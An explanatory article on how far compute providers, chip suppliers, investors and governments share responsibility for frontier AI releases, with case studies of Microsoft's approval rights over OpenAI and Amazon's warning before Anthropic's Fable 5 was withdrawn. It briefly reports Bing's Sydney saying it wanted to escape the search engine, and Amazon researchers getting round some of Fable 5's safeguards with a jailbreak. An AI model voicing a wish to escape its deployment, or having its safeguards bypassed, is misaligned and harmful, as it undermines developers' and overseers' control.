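# Responsibility of compute providers, chip suppliers and funders for frontier AI release decisions

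## Who has a say in the release of a frontier AI model

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, train them, and each company formally decides for itself who may use its models. But training and running these models takes specialised chips, large data centres and a lot of money, much of which comes from cloud companies, chip makers, investors and governments. These outsiders cannot order or cancel a release, but some can refuse consent to it, withhold money or chips, pass on a warning, or end a contract the developer needs. Whether that makes them partly responsible for a release depends on what they could do and on what "responsible" means.

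### From training to withdrawal

Releasing a model involves a series of decisions over time. The developer, the company that trains the model and formally decides on its release, chooses to train it, tests it, gives access to a few users, and then opens it to everyone. A release decision is any decision about whether to make the model available, to whom and with what safeguards, including later decisions to restrict or withdraw it. Training and testing come before these decisions, but they determine what can be released.

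Developers sometimes delay training a model. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Pre-training is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a dataset. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first.

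The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, sets out who formally decides whether a tested model can be made available. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Suppliers and customers have no role in this procedure. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group may recommend approving deployment, evaluating the model further or strengthening protections. A model that reaches the "High" capability level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development, regardless of release plans.

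Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI counted 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Developers set these rules for themselves, and Anthropic (2026) called its policy a voluntary framework when it announced the third version.

Access also comes in degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud or API access, downloadable, and fully open. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model on somebody else's servers. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a gradual release that starts with a few selected companies on a hosted API, so that the developer can update or shut down every copy with little disruption. Once anyone can download the weights, the numbers that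 make up the trained model, recalling the model is no longer practical.

Outside parties lose much of their leverage over a model once people can download it. A company that rents out servers keeps some leverage over a hosted model for as long as it is in use, because the model needs those servers every day, but someone with a downloaded copy can run it wherever they can find the hardware.

### The outside parties and their means of influence

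Compute providers rent out the computing power that developers use to train or run models. Chip suppliers make the processors in those providers' data centres. Investors provide capital, government funders give grants or other public money, and government customers buy access to finished models. A non-controlling party is any of these that has no formal power to make the developer's release decision. The roles overlap considerably. Nvidia, for example, supplies chips to AI developers and owns shares in some of them.

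What such parties have instead of formal power are means of influence, which is to say anything short of formal control that can change a decision:

- An approval right is a contractual right to refuse consent to a specified kind of decision. Microsoft has had such rights over OpenAI.
- A termination right lets a supplier end a contract. SpaceX has one in the lease that gives Anthropic some of its computing power.
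- Money can arrive in instalments, with conditions, or not at all. An investor can sit out the next funding round.
- Supply matters when it is scarce. A chip maker with more orders than stock chooses whom to serve first.
- Distribution gives a cloud company a gate to keep. In 2023, customers could reach OpenAI's commercial services only through Microsoft's cloud, as Cobbe, Veale and Singh noted in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023).
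- Information can move a developer, or a government, without any contract behind it. Amazon gave a warning in the episode around the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model.
- Custom has its own pull. A defence ministry can specify which uses a model must permit and buy elsewhere if the developer refuses.

Outsiders have only a partial view of who has a say in a model's release. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have documented relatively little about the relationships between organisations in AI supply chains.

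A government can regulate a developer, fund it and buy from it at the same time. A government that regulates has legal authority to forbid a release or attach conditions to it, and the developer must obey, so part of the release decision belongs to the state. A government that only funds or buys has only the say its contracts give it, like any other outside party. In the essay that announced Anthropic's delay, Amodei asked for a regulatory authority able to ban the release of a model that proves too dangerous.

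On 2 June 2026, US President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It instructs agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials. Under Section 3(c), these provisions cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

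About three weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the administration had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first. He said the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, as Stan reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026). If Altman described it accurately, officials had something close to an approval right over each early customer. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the system that grew out of the order "de facto" licensing. The White House finalised the framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so it is hard to judge how free a developer is to refuse. The order also doesn't change any powers agencies have under other laws. Still, the reporting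 on GPT-5.6 describes a request rather than a legal command, so in that case the government looks like a very strong non-controlling party and not yet a regulator.

### Three meanings of responsibility

Calling a company responsible for a release can mean that it helped cause the outcome, that it had a duty to act, or that it owes compensation to people the model harmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists causality, role-responsibility and liability among the notions that overlap with moral responsibility, and an older edition of the entry notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability.

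Causing harm, having a duty to act and having to pay are different kinds of responsibility, and a party can have one without the others. An insurer pays for a car crash that it did nothing to cause. A lifeguard has a duty to a swimmer whom somebody else pushed in. A chip maker plays some causal part in everything its chips compute, but it would be odd to make it pay for all the harm that results. So the claim that a cloud company "shares responsibility" for a release could mean only that the company should have passed on what it knew, or it could mean that the company should pay the victims, which would be very expensive. Lawmakers can place duties on cloud companies without making them pay for a developer's mistakes.

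### Formal control and the board-based test

Formal control is the legal power to make a company's decisions. It can come from a majority of votes, the right to appoint the board, or the law. A board-based test holds whoever has board seats or votes responsible for the release and treats everyone else as only a supplier, lender or customer.

There is a lot to say for this test. It is clear and easy to apply because it relies on a company's share register and articles, not on what a cloud executive said in private. A firm can therefore know whether the test covers it before signing a contract. The test also keeps duties with the people who can carry them out. OpenAI's leadership can order another month of testing, whereas a company that sells it processors cannot and may never see the results. More generally, the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Designing Responsibility* (2017)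 that sanctioning people who could not have prevented an outcome is unfair and a poor incentive, because people respond to sanctions for things they can reasonably believe are their responsibility. He was writing about individuals inside organisations, but the argument applies to suppliers as well.

A looser rule that made suppliers liable for influence alone could also backfire. Suppliers would have reason to learn as little as possible about a model's risks and to warn nobody about them. Or they might demand a say in every release, and a developer with several such partners could end up with nobody clearly in charge of the decision.

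Most proposed rules for algorithmic accountability assume that whoever they target has the power to control the system, according to a reviewer of Cobbe and colleagues' paper on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is carried out by the signatories' own management. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, single-page agreement on internal controls, audits and outside evaluation. In December the companies agreed to aim for a review of compliance by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Nvidia and SpaceX took part alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, but each company's committee is to review only that company's compliance.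 The commitments don't cover what a chip supplier or data-centre landlord should do about another company's model.

The board-based test is coarse because it treats a chip maker that ships processors and never hears of the model the same way as a cloud company with a contractual right to block the launch. It is also easy to avoid, since an investor can turn down a board seat and keep all its contract rights. Courts and competition authorities have other tests that cover influence without control, though they developed them for other purposes.

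### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980) described this difficulty in government in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He argued that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a modern state's decisions that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. He thought that the usual answers, which rest on hierarchy or on collective responsibility, distort the idea of responsibility. The board-based test closely resembles the answer from hierarchy. Thompson preferred to ask what each person had caused and how freely they had acted.

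Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem to computing in 1996. She pointed out that groups and organisations usually produce computer systems, often with components that others developed. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) quotes her observation that when something goes wrong, the most obvious causes frequently "do not converge with its locus of decision making". This can be true of a frontier release, where one company may decide to release a model that runs in another company's data centre.

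Cobbe and colleagues extended the idea of many hands from a single organisation to a chain of organisations. Software developers now build on cloud services that other firms supply, and each firm controls its own part. Some of these firms may be influential, but there is typically "no one actor in overall control". Power in the chain depends on which firm needs the other more, so a cloud provider has more power than a small developer that needs it more than it needs the developer, whatever their shareholdings. Cobbe and colleagues regard Amazon, Microsoft and Google as systemically important because they operate at several points in many chains.

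Their paper is mostly about businesses that build applications on somebody else's model, in supply chains that can change from one request to the next. The chain behind a frontier release has fewer links, its main contracts can last for years, and the parties know who the others are. Identifying who contributed to a release should therefore be easier than in the cases they had in mind. Their point about dependence applies better to frontier releases, though the dependence can be mutual, because a cloud company that has built data centres for one very large customer also needs that customer.

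Braham and van Hees (2009) doubt that the problem goes as deep as Thompson suggested. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, they argue that conclusions of this kind are too quick and come mainly from a faulty method. Elsewhere they distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for an outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. Fragmentation seems to describe a frontier release better. A developer might be responsible for launching without a safeguard, and a compute provider for hosting the model after learning of the fault.

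### Power, knowledge, conduct and the likely alternative

In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson holds people responsible for an outcome to the extent that their acts or omissions helped cause it and did not come from ignorance or compulsion. These criteria give four points for comparing parties, whether officials or companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia: what each party could do, what it knew, what it did, and what would probably have happened otherwise. Thompson wrote his criteria for individuals, but he also held that one can fine an organisation or condemn its behaviour without first settling whether it is a moral agent.

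A party's power depends on the options it actually had. According to Thompson, officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they did not choose the range of options available to them. In his example, regulators may have had to permit deep-water oil drilling, but they had the authority to require more spending on safety. Similarly, an investor that cannot stop a launch may be able to make its next payment conditional on further tests.

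Knowledge includes what a party should have known. Thompson argues that ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent, and that an executive can be responsible without having foreseen the particular mistake if mistakes of that kind were probable. What AI suppliers knew or should have known will often be the hardest point to establish. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that knowledge of risks tends to stay inside individual firms in the supply chain, most likely because of commercial confidentiality. A compute provider that does not know what a model can do may be honestly ignorant or may have deliberately avoided finding out.

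Conduct includes staying silent and continuing to supply, as well as approving, warning and withdrawing. Thompson advises describing the outcome narrowly. It is much easier to say who let a particular model stay online for a week after a particular report than to say who caused "the harm from AI", which is nearly impossible.

Suppliers' best argument is that if they had refused, a rival would have stepped in. Thompson calls this the excuse from alternative cause, and he objects that if it excuses one party, it excuses them all, and nobody is responsible. If three cloud companies would each have hosted the model, for example, each could point to the other two. Following the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, Thompson instead counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. By this test, the company that hosted the model is a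 cause even if its rivals would have hosted it.

Assigning blame for something that has already happened does not show that a duty on the supplier would have changed anything. For anyone deciding where to place duties, it matters a great deal what would happen if the supplier refused to serve the developer. A duty on one supplier alone will achieve little if the developer can replace that supplier within a week, but if replacement would take a year, a refusal could delay the launch by months. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility by contribution, knowledge, control and preventive capacity. Preventive capacity is the closest of these to the likely effect of a refusal, but the two can differ because a supplier may be able to cut off its own service at once and still be unable to prevent the release.

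## Microsoft's approval rights over OpenAI

Microsoft became OpenAI's main outside investor in 2019 and was its only cloud computing supplier for several years. In 2023, Altman told the US Senate that Microsoft "has no board seat and does not control OpenAI". Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, later sued both companies. The case made many internal emails, texts and depositions public before he lost it in May 2026 for suing too late, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that went through more than 200 of the documents, cautions that Musk's side selected the latest batch to support his claims. The documents still show in unusual detail what a backer could do without board votes, which a test based on board seats would not capture.

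### What the contracts gave Microsoft

In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI LP, a for-profit company that OpenAI's nonprofit had created to raise capital. The federal court set out the terms in its January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, available on FindLaw. Microsoft received rights to profits of up to $20 billion and became the exclusive cloud supplier to both the nonprofit and the company. This first contract also gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to commercialise one OpenAI model for a year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source.

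The same deal gave Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions", according to an internal OpenAI memo described by GeekWire. These included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Such decisions needed approval from a majority of the limited partners (investors who don't manage the partnership), with votes weighted by how much money each had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could veto these decisions, but it could not make OpenAI do anything.

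None of these decisions is about releasing a model, but a veto over mergers could still affect safety. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he ran Anthropic, had pushed for a "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter. Under this clause, OpenAI would stop competing with, and give its resources to, any rival that came closer to safely building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. As the 2019 deal closed, Amodei found out that Microsoft could veto any such merger, according to Tech Brew's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation that drew on his notes.

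The terms changed several times after that. The table is based on the court's order up to 2024 and on the companies' joint statements after that: *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) and *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, April 2026).

| Date | Microsoft's money or stake | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | Exclusive cloud supply, a one-year exclusive licence to one model, approval rights over major decisions |
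| March 2021 | $2 billion more | More supercomputing for OpenAI, wider rights for Microsoft to commercialise the results |
| January 2023 | $10 billion more | More supercomputing, wider rights again |
| Late 2024 | $750 million more | Investment in the for-profit subsidiary |
| October 2025 | Roughly 27% of the new for-profit company | Licence to 2032, $250 billion of new cloud purchases by OpenAI, no more right of first refusal over its computing |
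| April 2026 | Remains a major shareholder | Licence no longer exclusive, OpenAI free to sell all its products on any cloud |

*Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that the 2023 agreement also gave Microsoft the right to embed 20 engineers across OpenAI's operations. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, acknowledged that this would make one in ten engineers at OpenAI a Microsoft employee. Microsoft would therefore have had a harder time than most suppliers plausibly claiming that it had little idea what its customer was building.

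### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI's current release approval procedure gives suppliers no role, but Microsoft used to have one. Microsoft (2023) described it in its response to the UK government before that year's AI Safety Summit. The two companies had set up the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached a threshold had to be reviewed before its first release or before "downstream deployment", which would include building it into another product such as Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The review included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft said that several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through the process.

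Microsoft helped to examine OpenAI's most capable models before their public release. But Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who sat on the OpenAI nonprofit's board, learned from screenshots on social media that ChatGPT had launched in November 2022, according to testimony quoted by GeekWire. Under a test based on board membership, they would be at least partly responsible for that launch, but anyone at Microsoft who knew about it in advance would not be.

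It is much less clear whether the safety board could block a release. Both companies took part in it, but it is hard to establish who the members were, how they settled disagreements, or whether a negative finding was binding. This matters for Microsoft's responsibility because its representatives' approval was a real decision only if they could stop a launch. Even if they could only comment, Microsoft had good information about the model and an opportunity to object, which is more than an ordinary cloud supplier has.

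In practice, the board seems to have depended on each company's willingness to submit to it. Microsoft bypassed it in India. According to Piedmont Exedra's report from the trial, Musk's lawyers contended that Altman did something similar when he released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. This remains an allegation, because the lawyers asked an expert witness to assume it was true and the witness had no first-hand knowledge of it.

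### GPT-4 in Bing in India

In 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft tested it on Bing users in India. The fullest account is an investigation by *The New Yorker*, summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the joint board. The users did not know which model they were using.

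Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, gave a matching account at the trial in May 2026. She testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent because she wanted the companies to have safety processes that people reliably followed by the time the technology became more powerful.

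Microsoft's account has changed. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models", and that the lessons had informed the new Bing. A spokesperson, Frank Shaw, later told *The New York Times* that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4. The company has since confirmed that they did, according to Madhyamam. The February 2023 statement may well be true of the tests in 2020 and 2021, since the models used in a long trial can change. But Microsoft did not explain in any of these statements why it did not wait for the review.

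The public evidence of harm is slight. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* dates public testing of the chatbot, code-named Sydney, to November 2022 and says that its problems were already evident then. Fortune (2023) also reported that users in India had encountered Sydney months before it became notorious in February 2023, when it told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. The users who complained in November may not have been talking to GPT-4.

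Microsoft was a controlling party in this case. It put GPT-4 into its own search engine and offered it to its own users, so the test was a release decision by Microsoft. It had reportedly heard OpenAI's advice and went ahead. Only Microsoft could decide what ran in Bing, so it can't say that a rival would have done the same. If the reported facts are right, Microsoft bears most of the responsibility for the test, although the consequences seem to have been minor.

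OpenAI, the developer, was the outsider in this case. It had supplied the model and advised against the test, but its own oversight then failed. McCauley heard about the test informally after a board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the episode was "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam adds that OpenAI's leadership did not know about the test at the time, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's advice against it. Perhaps some of its staff knew and the board did not.

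OpenAI reportedly gave a similar warning about Bing's wider launch. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, it urged Microsoft to add GPT-4 slowly because reducing the inaccurate and strange answers might take time, but Microsoft again went ahead. Once a developer has licensed a model to a partner, its internal safety procedure covers the partner's products only if the contract requires it and somebody enforces the contract.

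### November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman without consulting Microsoft. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, phoned Nadella and Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Microsoft's approval rights evidently did not help it, since the board could dismiss the chief executive without anyone's consent.

Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving. On the Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers drew up papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which could take in OpenAI's staff. On the Sunday night, Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. GeekWire reports that Microsoft estimated it would cost roughly $25 billion to absorb the staff and match their pay and the OpenAI shares they stood to lose.

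Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire all of OpenAI's employees "changed the calculus for us". According to Luciano-Adams, she said that it made the employees' threats to leave together much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. OpenAI's structure was supposed to protect the board from investors. It prevented Microsoft from outvoting the directors, but the directors could not stop Microsoft from offering jobs to the whole staff.

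Altman then asked Microsoft whether particular candidates to replace them would be acceptable, and Nadella and Scott answered, sometimes rejecting a candidate outright. Later testimony, covered by GeekWire, revealed that the people Nadella opposed included Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined the board later. But Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Larry Summers became a director even though Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought it "too risky" to let him decide Altman's future.

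Nadella explained that OpenAI's employees were about to quit en masse, which would have been very bad for both companies. He said he would have preferred not to hire them, but that losing them to competitors would have been worse. He also said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views on board candidates, and that the board could have ignored those views. He had objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. He mostly proposed business leaders because he thought OpenAI's problem was the board's maturity, not safety. Bret Taylor, who now chairs the board, noted that the outgoing directors technically appointed the new ones.

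Much of this is believable. The texts do show Altman asking for opinions, and Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees were already saying they would resign. Altman might have returned without any help from Microsoft. But Nadella's motives don't settle how much influence he had, and the board's ability to ignore him meant little if doing so might have left the company without employees. Toner says the offer changed what the directors thought they could do. She was on the losing side, but she is one of the few people who know how the directors reasoned.

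This changed who would oversee OpenAI's later release decisions, though none of it was itself a release decision. Campbell testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who left. That connection seems too indirect to make Microsoft answerable for any particular model OpenAI released afterwards. Microsoft also had a non-voting observer on the board from late 2023 until mid-2024. The observer could follow the board's discussions, which improved Microsoft's knowledge but did not change its formal power.

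### Whether an unused veto is influence

Michael Wetter, who leads corporate development at Microsoft, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had at one point contributed 98% of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit entity. GeekWire reported from the trial that he acknowledged Microsoft held effective approval rights over major corporate transactions, and said it had never rejected a request. In an earlier deposition, he had said Microsoft had no voting rights. Musk's lawyers argued that the approval rights amounted to control.

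Microsoft's record of never refusing a request is weak evidence about whether its veto mattered. OpenAI's requests may all have been reasonable. But people who need someone's consent usually find out beforehand what that person will accept and ask only for that, so OpenAI may have dropped requests it expected Microsoft to refuse. Determining whether the veto mattered requires looking at the bargaining before each request.

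The best-documented case is OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would give up its old structure, and Wetter testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered the change. A large investment led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of 2025, so OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent before then.

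The companies had a lot to bargain over, since Microsoft's bank valued OpenAI at between $122 billion and $177 billion, while OpenAI's bank valued it at $353 billion. They signed a non-binding memorandum in September 2025 and closed the deal on 28 October. Microsoft got a stake worth about $135 billion and a licence that now covers models built after AGI, and in return it gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing. OpenAI would have had to buy out Microsoft's profit rights even without the veto. Still, it seems very unlikely that Microsoft would have got the same terms without the power to refuse, so the veto gave it influence even though it never used it.

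That was influence over OpenAI's structure, however, and the public trial evidence does not show Microsoft using its approval rights to delay or speed up a model. The closest evidence is the October 2025 statement that OpenAI "is now able to release open weight models", meaning downloadable ones, if they meet certain capability criteria. The word "now" suggests that the earlier contracts had restricted such releases in some way, as the 2019 licence did for one model. Such a restriction makes it easier to withdraw a model later, although Microsoft's reasons for wanting one were presumably commercial.

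When Microsoft did press OpenAI about its products, it wanted revenue sooner. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI had to reach $100 million in revenue in 2022 for Microsoft to keep investing. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott set this condition for a next round that might reach $10 billion. This is only second-hand evidence of what Nadella and Scott said, but OpenAI did expand its sales effort in response. In January 2023, shortly before the $10 billion investment, Altman asked Nadella when he would like ChatGPT's paid version to launch. Nadella answered that "sooner is best", and it launched on 1 February. Altman had already said that he wanted to hurry because OpenAI was out of computing capacity, so this looks more like consultation than an order.

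Microsoft could have used its veto over the restructuring to seek concessions on other decisions, for example by asking for a binding safety board in exchange for its approval. By Thompson's reasoning about officials who say they had no choice, Microsoft is not excused just because its veto did not cover launches. But refusing would have been expensive. Wetter put Microsoft's total spending related to OpenAI at "upwards of $100 billion", and Nadella testified that the company had taken on "a massive dependency" on OpenAI, so Microsoft's threats would have been less credible than its share of the capital suggests.

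### The end of exclusivity

Microsoft's hold over OpenAI's supply weakened soon after the October 2025 agreement. Six days later, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion infrastructure deal with Amazon's cloud business. In February 2026, OpenAI raised as much as $110 billion without Microsoft's participation, as Windows Central's *Microsoft skipped OpenAI’s 110B raise and says 'we’re still good'* reported. Amazon also agreed to distribute OpenAI's platform for business agents. Microsoft suggested it might dispute that arrangement but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

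The amended agreement of 27 April 2026 removed most of the remaining exclusivity. OpenAI's products still ship first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need, but OpenAI can also offer all of them through other clouds. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap. The public statements of October 2025 and April 2026 don't mention approval rights over major decisions, so it is unclear whether any survived the restructuring.

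In 2022, OpenAI had no other cloud to turn to, so Microsoft could probably have delayed a launch by months by declining to run a new model. If Microsoft declined today, OpenAI would lose an important sales channel and some capacity, but other companies already host its models and would have strong reasons to take on more. A legal duty on Microsoft alone to refuse unsafe OpenAI models would therefore be much less effective now than in 2022. However, Microsoft still makes the release decision, as it did in India, when it builds an OpenAI model into its own products, such as Bing or its AI assistant, Copilot. Its licence to OpenAI's models runs until 2032.

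## Amazon's warning and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a call from Amazon's chief executive helped bring about the withdrawal of Anthropic's two most capable models, three days after their launch. Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors, but it is not known to hold a veto like the one Microsoft held over OpenAI's major corporate decisions. The US government ordered the withdrawal, and it already had its own worries about Anthropic. Amazon's share of the responsibility therefore depends on what its warning added to those worries and how it gave the warning.

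### Investor, supplier, reseller and rival

Amazon has invested in Anthropic since 2023. By 30 June 2026 it had put in $18 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), which took the figures from Amazon's quarterly report. Of this, $8 billion was in convertible notes, which are loans the lender can swap for shares, and $10 billion was in non-voting preferred stock. Amazon could invest up to $15 billion more. The Miami Herald cited estimates that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was in the mid-to-high teens as a percentage, worth $135 billion to $160 billion at the time.

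The reported terms give Amazon no right to approve or block a release. An independent body elects most of Anthropic's board, as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* explains, so Amazon could not have replaced the directors either. Under a test based on board control, Amazon would therefore not count as a party to the release decision.

Amazon is also one of Anthropic's main compute providers. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, between May 2026 and April 2036. It owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*. AWS also resells Anthropic's Claude models. It bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic, as Google and Microsoft do on their own clouds. Sales through the three companies' marketplaces rose from 11% of Anthropic's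 revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first six months of 2026.

All three cloud companies build or sell models that compete with Claude. When Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026, it warned investors that these companies could see its prices and commercial terms and favour their own models. It said that relying on them "creates complex dynamics that could give rise to conflicts of interest".

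Amazon also knew more about Anthropic's models than an ordinary reseller would. In April 2026 it was among the first 12 members of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shared a model called Mythos with selected companies. Mythos was unusually good at finding software flaws, and members were supposed to use it to fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them.

### From launch to shutdown

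Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden capabilities. Anthropic expected people to find narrower jailbreaks.

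Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the launch several times and nobody had objected. But officials complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had failed to honour the president's recent executive order on cybersecurity. The Decoder explains that Anthropic had not waited for the government to set up the clearinghouse that could have approved the release. The order's provisions were voluntary, though, so this was at most a breach of its spirit.

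Trust was already low because Anthropic had given Mythos access to about 50 organisations that were not on a list approved by officials, who suspected one of them of having ties to China. Even before Fable 5 came out, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Kahn (2026), an editor at *Fortune*, says the exact timing and Amazon's reason for running the tests are unclear. But the public launch was on Tuesday and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to officials on Thursday, so Anthropic had at most about two days to respond.

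On Thursday 11 June, Jassy had a call with White House officials that was scheduled to discuss something else. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he brought up the weakness and that the officials encouraged him to take it to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He also stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model, including other companies' models.

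A source quoted by Politico gave a different account, in which the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, could not establish whether Amazon ran its tests at the government's request. Amazon said only that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that it doesn't discuss the details. That statement fits the Politico account slightly better, but it is too general to confirm it. Answering a request from officials would be easier to defend than bringing up a partner's problem on an unrelated call.

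Officials then tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. They said they spent around 24 hours trying, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

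The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to either model. This included foreign nationals in the United States, even Anthropic's own staff, because export law can treat sharing technology with them as an export. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

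The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The government acted as a regulator and issued a legal order, whereas later that month officials reportedly only asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". He said it relied on powers that were not designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

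### How serious the weakness was

Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no developer could release anything. It also said governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

The next day David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's account in a post on X. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and officials had asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," he wrote, according to New Kerala (2026). According to Tom's Hardware, he said the government then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the problem.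 Sacks also denied any connection to an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of the company's models.

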